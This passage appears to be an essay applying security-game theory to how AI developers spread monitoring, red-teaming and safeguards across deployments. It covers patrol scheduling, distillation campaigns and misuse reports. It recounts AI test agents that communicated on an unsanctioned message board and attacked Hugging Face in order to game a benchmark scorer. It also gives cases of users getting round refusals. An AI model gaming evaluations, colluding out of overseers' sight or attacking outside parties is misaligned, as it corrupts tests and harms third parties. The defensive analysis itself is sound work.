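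One of their examples shows why. A defender with one patrol faces an attacker who will hit two of three targets. If the attacker hits the most sensitive target, the defender loses 11 if it is unpatrolled and 10 if it is patrolled. At each of the other two, the loss is 3 if unpatrolled and nothing if patrolled. When the attacker can see how often each target is patrolled, the defender patrols the sensitive target two-thirds of the time. This hardly reduces the damage from an attack there, but it is just enough to send both attacks to the other targets, for an expected loss of 5. When the attacker can't see the plan, it can't deter an attack on the sensitive target. The attacker always hits that target, and the defender does best to patrol only the other two, for an expected loss of 12.5.

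Even here, the defender should usually plan for an attacker who is watching. Against such an attacker, the watched plan loses 5 and the unwatched plan loses 12.5. If the attacker isn't watching and plays its equilibrium strategy, the watched plan loses about 12.8, only slightly more than the unwatched plan's 12.5. The unwatched plan is therefore better only if the defender is more than about 96% sure that nobody is watching.

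An AI developer has to take the case of several attacks seriously, because an attacker can try both A and B in the same afternoon. These results also allow for an attacker who may know the probabilities of coverage, but they don't apply to one who knows today's assignment.

### Airports, flights and ports

According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), ARMOR, a system based on these games, had been randomising road checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. A related program, IRIS, had scheduled federal air marshals since 2009, and another, PROTECT, had randomised Coast Guard patrol schedules in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

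ARMOR's designers were unsure what kind of attacker the airport would face. *A stochastic game framework for patrolling a border* (2022) reports that they used a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender assigns a probability to each of several kinds of attacker and seeks the patrol plan that does best on average. Finding that plan takes a lot of computation, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that the known exact methods work only for small security games.

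The Coast Guard system deals with attackers who choose badly. The title of a 2013 paper on it, which Kim and colleagues cite, describes the system as "quantal response-based". Under quantal response, an attacker is more likely to pick a better target but doesn't always pick the best one. If $V_i$ is what the attacker expects to gain at target *i*, the usual formula for the chance of an attack there is

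$$P_i=\frac{e^{\lambda V_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda V_j}} .$$

The number *λ* measures how well the attacker chooses targets. When *λ* is zero, the attacker picks at random, and as *λ* grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best target.

In the review team example, suppose *λ* = 0.1 and A and B are the only targets. The attacker is then about 2.7 times as likely to choose a target for every 10 points of extra expected harm. The best plan moves from 80% on A to about 88%, because some attackers will now hit A even when B is the better target, and those mistakes harm the developer more than mistaken attacks on B. The expected loss falls from 12.8 to 11.9, but it is 14.1 under this plan if the attacker chooses perfectly. A developer would therefore want good data on how attackers have actually chosen targets before relying on a value of *λ*.

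It is hard to say how well the patrol systems worked. In *AI for Social Impact* (2020), PROTECT's builders cite data from the Coast Guard's own evaluation showing that patrols became less predictable, as intended. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port after adopting the system, with no added resources. The builders present this as a success, but the increase could reflect better detection or more illicit activity. Either way, it does not show that the patrols prevented an attack.

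*Human-Agent Decision-making* calls the evaluation of these systems "quite limited". It considers TRUSTS, which planned patrols on the Los Angeles Metro against fare evasion, crime and terrorism, the only one truly tested in the field. Fare evasion happens every day, so a field test can count cases of it. Terrorist attacks on airports and ferries are so rare that a decade without one is little evidence of whether the patrols work.

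Kim and colleagues credit the patrol systems with saving the American government more than $100 million, citing two benefit-cost studies from 2020. They don't say how much of that, if any, comes from preventing attacks. The record supports the claims that agencies can run random schedules for years and that the schedules are hard to predict, but it contains much less evidence about whether they deterred attackers.

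AI developers could probably get better evidence, because attempts to misuse a public model are frequent. A developer could compare random review with a fixed schedule over a few months, but would still have to separate the rare serious attackers from everyone else who triggers a monitor.

### Assigning evaluators and models

Kim and colleagues propose using security games in the training, evaluation and deployment of AI models. Their proposal for evaluation is the closest to dividing red-team cycles. An organisation has to spread a limited number of reviewers, both human experts and weaker AI models, over fields such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding but do more harm in medicine. The game determines how often each field gets reviewers, who then use red-teaming and jailbreaks to test the model in the field they drew.

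In deployment, the scarce resource is the provider's most capable model. The provider can't afford to use it for every task, so the tasks become the targets, and an attacker looks for those that a weaker model handles. In training, the game is between an auditor and people who deliberately give bad feedback on a model's answers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of such feedback noticeably shifted a model's output. They recommend random or varied checks, because an auditor who always rechecks the same kind of sample would be easy to avoid.

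The evaluation and deployment proposals also let the attacker stand for ordinary failure. This is questionable, because moving reviewers to law doesn't make a model commit more medical mistakes. For such failures, past frequency is a better guide than the worst case. The games suit the part of the problem where someone is actually looking for the least-checked field.

The paper reports no experiment and lists many obstacles to its approach. An auditor setting the payoffs for training audits would have to know how much harm each corrupted sample causes, despite noise, colluding annotators and changing data. The payoffs for evaluation should reflect rare disasters more than average error. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make different kinds of mistakes, and no existing framework puts them on one scale. Many AI tasks combine several steps, so it isn't clear what counts as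 a single target. In deployment, the provider would have to run plans in real time while still learning which model fails at which task.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers won't see all of an auditing plan. They assume, as a precaution, that attackers are watching, and argue that a plan that works despite partial leaks will probably do well in milder conditions. The calculations above mostly support this for leaks of the policy. If the schedule leaks, the plan has to change, and in the review-team example the new plan uses no randomising.

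### Testing and repair as a Stackelberg game

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, October 2026) presents theorems and simulations for a narrower problem. It examines when a defender can protect a single AI system by finding and repairing its flaws.

They begin with a finite list of *N* possible attacks. In every round of testing, each attack that still works has at least a chance *ε* of discovery. The defender repairs whatever it discovers before the next round, and no later update undoes a repair. Their main coverage theorem says that the defender will then eventually have repaired everything, with probability one. If *T* is the number of rounds this takes,

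$$\Pr(T>t)\le N(1-\epsilon)^t .$$

A given attack survives each round with probability at most 1 − *ε*, so it survives *t* rounds with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*t*, and the chance that any of the *N* attacks survives is at most *N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of discovering each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none survives. Ten times as many attacks would add only about 230 rounds, whereas halving the chance of discovery would roughly double the total. The number of rounds needed therefore depends more on how hard the least discoverable attacks are to find than on how many attacks there are.

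Fixing every attack takes far fewer rounds when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose each round draws one of 1,000 attacks at random. If each repair fixes only the attack drawn, fixing all of them takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair fixes the whole family, it takes about 29.

These guarantees hold only under conditions that AI developers don't reliably meet. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks, the kind of setback that the theorem assumes won't happen. Allowing longer conversations or more tools also makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that if new attacks keep appearing, the defender can still eventually fix each vulnerability, but may never have all of them fixed at once.

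The second half of the paper is a Stackelberg game about money. The defender commits to a rate *m* at which it finds flaws before attackers do, and a rate *μ* at which it ends a successful attack. The attacker sees both and chooses how much effort to put into searching. It finds flaws at a rate *r* per unit of effort, pays *k* per unit, and gains *v* for each unit of time that a successful attack lasts. The first bit of effort yields a chance of success of *r*/*m*, and each success lasts 1/*μ* on average, so searching isn't worthwhile when

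$$m\,\mu\;\ge\;\frac{v\,r}{k} .$$

Because the rates multiply, raising both is often cheapest. Suppose the right-hand side is 4, both rates start at 1, and raising either by one costs 1. Raising discovery alone to 4 costs 3, while raising both rates to 2 costs 2. If the defender decides that stopping every attack is too expensive, it accepts some attacks but may still pay for faster repair so that they end sooner.

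Both rates are divisible, so the defender doesn't need to randomise. But the condition deters an attacker only if the attacker knows both rates. An attacker can judge how quickly a developer repairs flaws by watching old jailbreaks stop working, but will find it harder to judge how many flaws the developer's testers have found first.

Majumdar and Chavan computed the best plan for 25,921 combinations of costs. In one case where attacking was very cheap, a defender that could pay for both discovery and faster repair had a total cost of 4.10, against 6.57 for one that could pay only for discovery. Simulated attacks succeeded at close to the predicted rates (for example, 33.4% against a predicted 33.3%), which confirms the algebra. The costs and rates are illustrative, and the simulations involved no actual AI system.

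The model also makes the defender's loss proportional to how long a successful attack lasts. That is reasonable when an attacker is using a capable AI model for free, because cutting off access ends the harm. If the attacker wants one dangerous set of instructions, the harm is done as soon as the AI model answers, and faster repair only protects against later attackers. The model also can't divide a budget between A, B and C, because its attacker has only one system to search and can only search harder or give up.

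## When the attacker's gain is not the developer's loss

So far, the attacker in the example has gained exactly what the developer lost. When the gain and loss differ, the conflict is non-zero-sum, and each deployment has both a developer loss $L_i$ and an attacker value $v_i$, which is what the attacker gains if an attack there succeeds. The attacker picks the deployment where $s_i v_i$ is highest, and the developer loses $s_i L_i$ there on average. A developer that plans only from its own losses may protect deployments this attacker wouldn't target. Planning from the attacker's values avoids that, but only if the developer knows those values.

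### What attackers want

Many attackers want money. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included financially motivated criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and political activists. An extortionist values stolen data at the ransom the victim will pay, which may be much less than the harm the theft causes.

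Only one of these cases, which involved copying, featured Fable or Mythos. In the others, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't a representative sample, and the safeguards on Fable may have kept some attackers away. But a fraudster often doesn't need the most capable model, whereas someone who wants to copy a model has good reason to target the best one.

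Copying here means distillation, which is training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. It says such copying gives competitors powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A deployment's value to attackers can therefore change within a day, even if the developer's estimate of the harm stays the same.

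OpenAI found a similar campaign in July 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users in two days, then found related activity across more than 15,000 users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators were after "protected reasoning", the model's internal record of working through a task, which can help others reproduce its abilities. OpenAI linked a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot but couldn't tell whether one actor ran the whole campaign. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of such accounts each week.

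The copier saves on research, but the developer's loss is harder to state. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a copy may have the original's hacking or biology skills without its safeguards. Much of the harm could therefore fall on third parties and add nothing to the copier's gain. It's also unclear how much each leak matters. In OpenAI's own experiment, a model trained on another model's exact reasoning usually did better at first than one trained on what ordinary users see. OKdiario reports that after further training, it stayed ahead only with the largest amount of computing tested.

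Copiers also pay for access. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by blocking them. Both sides can therefore profit from the same exchanges for a while, which is impossible in a zero-sum conflict.

Even so, Anthropic now protects its models heavily against copying. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods cut the data attackers harvest by around 90 to 99%, or between three and seven halvings. The company calls these safeguards roughly as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Such strong protection would be strange if copying only cost Anthropic some sales. It makes more sense if the company also considers what others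 might do with a copy, or has decided to protect what attackers want most.

Some attackers want prestige. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, suggests that terrorists may prefer the Statue of Liberty or Disneyland's castle to targets where an attack would do more damage, because people abroad would recognise these landmarks. Similarly, someone who publishes a jailbreak of a famous chatbot gets attention whether or not anyone could use the jailbreak to do harm.

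An attacker may also want a target only as a route to something else. One criminal described in Anthropic's September report broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

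METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of them had tasks that nobody could complete as intended, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. METR's staff relied for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, but they also had the raw reasoning from about 1,300 runs to support their view of the motive. The agents stood to gain a better test score, which had nothing to do with the harm to Hugging Face, so a list of targets ranked by potential damage would have been a poor way to predict which ones they would attack.

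### Tailoring the plan to a copier

Suppose the developer's losses are still 64 for A, 16 for B and 4 for C, but the attacker is a copier who values A at 16, B at 64 and C at 4. Perhaps B runs the coding model that the copier wants to imitate, while A could help someone make a weapon but a competitor would learn little from it.

To minimise the copier's best expected gain, the developer equalises the copier's expected gains across the deployments instead of its own expected losses. It puts two units on A and four on B, so that the copier's expected gain is 4 whichever of the three deployments it attacks. If the copier attacks B, the developer's expected loss is 1, compared with 4 under the loss-based plan, which uses the same budget but puts four units on A and two on B.

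The tailored plan is dangerous if the developer has misjudged the attacker's motive. Suppose the attacker is really a saboteur, who values each deployment at what the developer would lose there. The plan puts only two units on A, so the saboteur attacks A and the developer loses 16.

Under the loss-based plan, the developer's expected loss is 4 at every deployment. Either attacker therefore causes an expected loss of 4, and no other attacker could cause more. The developer can guarantee this without knowing the attacker's motives.

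If the developer is confident to degree *p* that it faces the copier and otherwise expects the saboteur, the tailored plan is better when

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 16<4,\qquad p>0.8 .$$

So the developer needs to be more than 80% sure of the motive before it goes all the way to the tailored plan. It can also go part of the way. Moving *t* units from A to B, starting from the loss-based plan, changes the loss to $4\cdot 2^{-t}$ against the copier and $4\cdot 2^{t}$ against the saboteur. The average is lowest when

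$$2^{2t}=\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Below 50% confidence, the developer should move nothing. At 80%, it should move one unit, which gives three units each to A and B and an expected loss of 3.2, compared with 4 for either of the other plans. It should move both units only when its confidence reaches about 94%.

| Units on A, B and C | Loss to the copier | Loss to the saboteur | Confidence needed to beat the loss-based plan |
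|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 (loss-based) | 4 | 4 | – |
| 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 8 | 67% |
| 2, 4, 0 (tailored) | 1 | 16 | 80% |

A developer might reach 80% confidence about the traffic from a known copying campaign, but would find it harder to be that sure about the next serious attacker, who may not resemble the last one.

### Powell's theorem

The tailored plan is meant to reduce the developer's losses, but it doesn't use them as an input. Powell proved in 2009 that it doesn't need to. When a defender allocates limited resources first and an attacker then chooses a site, the defender's equilibrium plan minimises the attacker's best gain, even if the game isn't zero-sum. Among the sites that give the attacker this gain, the attacker strikes the one where the defender loses least.

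In the example, the tailored plan holds the attacker's best expected gain to 4, and any other division of the six units leaves a higher gain at some deployment. Suppose the attacker chooses that deployment under another division. Because it is worth more than 4 to the attacker, the tailored plan protects it until the expected gain from attacking it is exactly 4. It is therefore still one of the attacker's best targets under the tailored plan, but an attack there is less likely to succeed and the developer's expected loss is lower. If the attacker breaks ties in the developer's favour, the tailored plan can't do worse than the alternative.

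The developer's losses matter only for breaking the tie. If the developer's loss from a successful attack on A were 6,400 instead of 64, the developer would still put two units on A and four on B, and the attacker would still attack B. The same is true of Korzhyk and colleagues' result for attackers who can't see the plan.

The argument assumes that the developer knows how much the attacker values each target, and that the attacker sees the protection plan and then attacks once. It also assumes that protection can be divided into small amounts, and that protecting one deployment does nothing for the others. The attacker's gain and the developer's loss must both fall in proportion to the attack's chance of success. If several targets offer the attacker the same expected gain, the attacker is assumed to choose the one the developer would prefer.

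Differences in value can also remove the need to randomise in a Blotto game. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2010), in *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum Colonel Blotto games*, show that fixed plans form an equilibrium in some games where the sides value the fronts differently.

### Ties and taste for risk

A real copier has no reason to break ties in the developer's favour. Under the tailored plan, A, B and C all offer an expected gain of 4, but a copier who chooses A causes an expected loss of 16 instead of 1. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum conflict, because targets that tie for the attacker also tie for the defender.

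The developer can fix this by making B slightly more attractive. With 2.1 units on A, 3.9 on B and none on C, the copier's expected gains are about 3.7, 4.3 and 4, so it strictly prefers B. The developer's expected loss there is about 1.07. Accepting the extra 0.07 makes it certain that this copier will choose B, provided the estimates of its values are right.

A larger margin also protects against errors in those estimates. With 2.1 units on A and 3.9 on B, the copier switches to A if A is worth more than about 18 to it, rather than the estimated 16. With 2.5 units on A and 3.5 on B, the loss at B rises to 1.4, but the copier stays at B until A is worth 32, twice the estimate. Few developers could estimate an attacker's values to within 15%, so the larger margin is probably worth the extra loss at B.

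In *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015) look for the plan that does best if ties break against the defender and the attacker may dislike risk to an unknown degree. Most work on Stackelberg security games assumes that ties break in the defender's favour.

Their example has one patrol and two targets. The standard plan covers the first target 40% of the time and the second 60%, which gives the attacker the same expected payoff at both. A risk-averse attacker prefers the first, where the prize is smaller but success is more likely. If the defender loses 100 from an uncovered attack there and gains 1 from stopping one, its average payoff under the standard plan is about −60. The defender could instead always cover the first target, which would send the attacker to the second, where the defender would lose 1.

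The copier example also depends on the attacker's attitude to risk. Even after the tie repair, an attack on B succeeds only about 7% of the time, while an attack on the unprotected C is certain to succeed. A copier that prefers a sure gain of 4 to that small chance of 64 will attack C. The developer then loses 4, which is no better than under the loss-based plan, and has also left A exposed to saboteurs. Qian and colleagues prove that the attacker's attitude to risk doesn't matter in zero-sum games, so a developer facing only saboteurs could ignore it.

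### When the attacker's values are unknown

Bier summarises a model she built with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson, in which the defender has only a probability distribution over the attacker's values. The defender may think the attacker probably values roughly what the defender does, but can't rule out other preferences. The attacker knows its own values and, as in Powell's model, sees the allocation before it strikes.

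If protection has diminishing returns and no finite amount makes a target perfectly safe, there is a single equilibrium and neither side randomises. The defender still can't predict the attack with certainty, because it doesn't know which kind of attacker it faces. *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information* also finds an essentially unique equilibrium for a defender who moves first without knowing the attacker's values.

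The example of the copier and the saboteur is a small version of this problem, with two kinds of attacker. Suppose the two are equally likely. Without knowing the motive, the developer can do no better than the loss-based plan, which loses 4. If it could learn the motive before allocating its units, its loss would be about 1 in half of cases and 4 in the rest, or 2.5 on average. Adding one unit of protection instead would reduce the loss to 3, and adding two would reduce it to about 2.4. Investigating who is behind suspicious accounts can therefore be worth nearly as much as increasing the protection budget by a third. Bier also cites a suggestion that intelligence may sometimes be more cost-effective than defending against particular attacks.

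Such information is especially valuable when there are many similar targets. If *N* targets look identical to the defender, each has a 1/*N* chance of attack. As *N* grows, this chance shrinks while the cost of protecting each target stays about the same, so a defender that can choose how much to spend eventually does best by protecting none of them individually. A developer with ten thousand similar customer applications is in roughly this position unless it can tell which few an attacker would want.

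### Protecting a deployment too well

Bier shows that extra protection at one target, even if free, can do more harm than good by sending attacks elsewhere. If a defender can't improve a badly protected target, it may do better to throw resources away than to spend them on a target that is already very secure.

Take only A and B, and suppose that A is stuck at two units, so that attacks there succeed a quarter of the time. The developer has no idea which deployment the attacker prefers, and it puts the chance of an attack on A at $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. (This is the exact chance if the attacker's two values are independent draws from the same exponential distribution.) The expected loss is then

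$$\frac{64\,s_A^2+16\,s_B^2}{s_A+s_B} .$$

With B unprotected, the expected loss is 16. It falls as the developer protects B, and reaches a minimum of about 9.9 when attacks on B succeed 31% of the time. Protecting B further raises the expected loss. If B were perfectly safe, every attack would go to A and the expected loss would be 16 again.

This is a problem for companies where each product team looks after its own deployment, because teams can make their own deployments safer and still increase the company's loss. Suppose the developer has used the tie-repair plan, and the copier is heading for B at an expected loss of 1.07. The team running B adds one unit from its own budget, so the copier now prefers C, and the loss rises to 4. The team running C then does the same, and the copier moves to A, where the loss is 14.9, about fourteen times what it was at the start.

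Bier compares one defender protecting two similar targets with two defenders who each care only about their own target. The separate defenders spend more in total and are worse off overall, because part of each one's spending shifts attacks to the other. She calls this a security race. A central protection budget avoids the race only if whoever controls the budget considers all deployments together, and Bier notes that nominally central agencies often don't.

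The same reasoning affects how a developer should read its logs. Under the tailored plan, the developer wanted attackers to choose B, where attacks do the least harm. If a manager sees B attracting all the attacks and strengthens it, the next attack may be on A. Bier says that occasional small or moderate attacks could be a sign of a successful defence. Such attacks could equally result from a poor defence, so the developer has to check what an attacker would do next if B were harder to attack.

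### When to publish the defences

In Bier's model, the defender prefers its allocation to be public. The proof is that a defender who moves first and openly could always choose the plan it would have used in secret, so publicity can't make its best result worse. It may also find a better plan, because an attacker who sees that the most valuable targets are well protected may choose one where an attack does less harm. An attacker with worthwhile alternatives may decide not to attack at all.

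The copier shows how much this can matter. Suppose it can't see the plan and ignores C. In equilibrium, the developer still puts two units on A and four on B, but the copier now has to attack A one time in 17. If it never did, the developer would shift units from A to B, and A would become the better target. The developer's expected loss in equilibrium is about 1.9. If the developer publishes the tie-repair plan, the copier always attacks B and the loss falls to 1.07.

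In this example, the developer only has to publish how strong the protection is at each deployment. It doesn't have to explain how a classifier works or where its remaining flaws are, and doing so could raise the attacker's chance of success and cancel the benefit. The case for publishing also assumes that the plan is good. Bier points out that a defender who has protected low-value targets and left valuable ones open may be better off keeping the plan secret. And as in the review team example, a developer that can't divide a resource should hide where it is assigned that day.

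An attacker with false beliefs about a defence can end up attacking an unexpected target. In the Hugging Face case, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark required, but they didn't rely on this because they reasoned as if the scorer checked how each answer had been obtained. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never had such a check, and the agents could have cheated without OpenAI noticing. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' effort to get around this imagined check. If they had known how scoring really worked, they would have had less reason to attack an outside company, though OpenAI would have had a corrupted benchmark.

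### Attackers the model leaves out

Bier's model requires the value an attacker places on each target to stay the same whatever the defender does. This excludes hackers who attack the most secure systems for the challenge, a group AI developers have to deal with. Publicizing defenses can backfire with these hackers, because a reputation for strong protection makes a system more attractive to them.

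It also excludes attackers who use protection as a clue. Someone who wants to do the most harm but doesn't know which deployment is the most dangerous could look for the one with the tightest access limits. Bier suggests that a defender facing such an attacker might hide its investments or protect something worthless as a decoy. This would be difficult for AI developers that publish system cards, since the cards disclose which models have dangerous capabilities. It might work better for details that the cards omit, such as which customer's version of a model can reach sensitive files.

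Levelling can fail against attackers who want a challenge. Suppose that each unit of protection halves a hacker's chance of success but doubles the prestige of succeeding. The hacker's expected gain at each deployment then stays the same however much protection the developer adds. A hacker who starts with the same values for the deployments as the copier will therefore attack B under every plan. Against this hacker alone, the developer should put all six units on B, which cuts the expected loss to 0.25. But A would then have no protection, and a saboteur who noticed could cause the full loss of 64.

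## Deterrence, and attacks that move elsewhere

In the running example, the attacker always attacks somewhere, so protecting one deployment can only change the target or make the attack less likely to succeed. A real attacker can also give up, or look outside the company for what it wants. The value of this outside option, *K*, includes the costs and risks the attacker avoids by not attacking any of the developer's deployments. The attacker attacks only when its best expected gain is greater than *K*, so the developer can prevent an attack by keeping the expected gain at every deployment at or below *K*.

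### The price of deterrence

In the zero-sum version of the example, six units hold the attacker's expected gain to 4. An attacker with an outside option worth 4 then has no reason to attack, and the developer loses nothing. Deterring the attacker takes nine units if the outside option is worth only 2, and twelve if it is worth 1. These figures come from the earlier levelling formula, with the value of the outside option, *K*, in place of $\theta$. Each halving of *K* requires one more unit for every deployment that needs protection, or three units once all three need it.

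Against a single attacker, deterrence either works completely or not at all. If the developer uses six units because it believes *K* is 4, but *K* is actually 3.9, the attacker still attacks and the expected loss is 4. Deterring attackers with different motives also takes more units. If *K* is 4, six units are enough to deter either the saboteur or the copier from the previous section, but deterring both takes eight, four on A and four on B.

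The developer can also try to raise *K*. Bier defines the attacker's opportunity cost to include the resources an attack uses up, the expected harm from retaliation and the value of attacking someone else instead. Raising *K* from 2 to 4, for instance by tracing attackers and reporting them to the police, would save the developer three units. Bier suggests that this may work better than strengthening individual targets when there are too many to protect.

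AI is probably lowering *K* for many attackers. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that automation reduces the skill and labour a hacking campaign takes but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, which makes some previously marginal targets worth attacking. Safeguards that used to deter these attackers may no longer do so.

### Why a better outside option can call for more spending

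Bier finds that the developer's best level of spending first rises and then falls as the attacker's outside option improves. The example shows why, if the developer can choose how many units to buy and each unit costs as much as a loss of 1.

If the developer can't deter the attacker, its best plan is to buy six units and accept an expected loss of 4, for a total of 10. Deterrence is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than ten units.

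| Attacker's outside option | Units needed to deter | Units the developer should buy | Does the attack come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | No |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | No |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 64 | 0 | 0 | No |

Spending jumps when the outside option reaches about 1.6, where deterrence becomes affordable, then falls as the option rises further because deterring the attacker takes less spending. In Bier's model the defender is unsure of the attacker's values, so spending changes less abruptly, but for the same reasons. When *K* is small, raising it makes protection more valuable because protection can then prevent some attacks altogether. When *K* is large, an attack is already unlikely, so the defender would rarely use the protection it bought.

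Bier's examples come from the second case. Countries spend little on defense against their allies, who would have a lot to lose by attacking. She also suggests that Americans learned from the attacks of September 11, 2001, that the opportunity cost of attacking was lower than they had believed, and so spent more on defense.

The same applies when someone releases a capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It gives a better alternative to attackers who could use it instead of the developer's model. The developer might then spend more on safeguards, because it can now drive these attackers away, or less, because most of them have already left. Either way, the developer's losses may fall while the harm to everyone else stays the same or grows.

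### Three reasons for a quiet log

Suppose a developer strengthens B and attacks on B stop. The attackers may have given up, moved to A or C, or moved to another company's model or an open-weight one. B's logs look the same in all three cases. A developer that links accounts across its deployments may notice attackers arriving at A or C, but it usually can't see what they do outside those deployments.

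Extra protection is sure to reduce total harm only if the attacker gives up rather than moving to another target. Suppose an attack on another developer's model would bring the attacker an expected gain of 4 and do 4 in expected harm. With five units of protection, the first developer can limit the attacker's expected gain from its own deployments to about 5.7, so the attacker strikes there. A sixth unit lowers that gain to 4 and sends the attacker to the other developer. The first developer's expected loss falls by about 5.7, but total expected harm falls by only about 1.7. If the attack on the other model did 10 in expected harm for the same gain, total expected harm would rise.

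Bier gives a similar example in which a technology makes buildings invulnerable but is so expensive that only buildings of more than 100 storeys use it. If attackers then turn to buildings of 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest towers are much safer, but society is hardly any safer. Likewise, an AI developer that put its strongest safeguards only on its newest model would achieve little against an attacker who could do nearly as much with last year's model.

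### Attackers who use several AI models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest published case of an operation continuing after a refusal. In October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators then found accounts spreading a hashtag named in the status report. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. The user also described operations that ran Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers.

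The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but another model didn't necessarily take over the planning. The user had already proposed a six-part plan, which human staff could have finished. The campaign seems to have achieved little. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, although OpenAI thinks it probably found only part of the activity. OpenAI learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back for help with the report.

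Other reports mostly describe attackers using several models side by side. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that more of the groups it banned appeared to do this. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with other models. One Russian operator used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for a video generator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes a Chinese-linked group that researched people with Gemini and other AI tools. These cases show that attackers have other models available, but an operator who needs both a chatbot and a video generator hasn't switched from one to the other.

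Anthropic's cases suggest that some attackers would rather find a way around a safeguard than move to another target. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants. When it refused, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid limits and detection. Another group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried, without success, more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group wanted that particular model, so an open-weight model would have been a poor substitute.

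This evidence is thin. The companies publish notable cases they caught, and none of these reports gives the share of blocked attackers who give up, try again or move elsewhere. A developer could estimate how many try again by following linked accounts after it strengthens a safeguard. To distinguish those who move elsewhere from those who give up, it would need data from other developers, and even then it would miss people who run a model on their own machines.

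### What happened after airports installed metal detectors

Research on terrorism has a longer record of displacement. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites work by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler which found that terrorists switched from skyjackings to kidnappings after airports installed metal detectors. An earlier study by Enders, Sandler and Jon Cauley followed attacks over time to estimate the short-, medium- and long-run effects of several policies, including metal detectors and stronger security at American embassies. Later research found that as governments and armies defended their own sites better, terrorists attacked businesses and private individuals more often.

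Mathews and Lowenberg conclude that spending on counterterrorism "very often" moves attacks to other targets. The change from skyjackings to kidnappings is better evidence of this than the AI cases, because researchers could follow both kinds of attack before and after airports installed metal detectors. But a rise in kidnappings doesn't prove that would-be hijackers were responsible.

The number of attacks is also a poor measure of harm. A kidnapping usually endangers fewer people than the hijacking of an airliner, so the metal detectors could have reduced total harm even if every hijacker had turned to kidnapping. Similarly, a safeguard that drives attackers to a much weaker AI model may be well worth deploying, but it is worth less if the other model is nearly as useful to them.

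### Weak targets that nobody attacks

Most internet users come to no harm each year, even though many ignore basic security advice. That would be hard to explain if attackers always found the weakest target. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain it by the cost of attacking people in large numbers. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attack on this scale has to make a profit on average, so many weak targets stay safe even when some of them would have been profitable.

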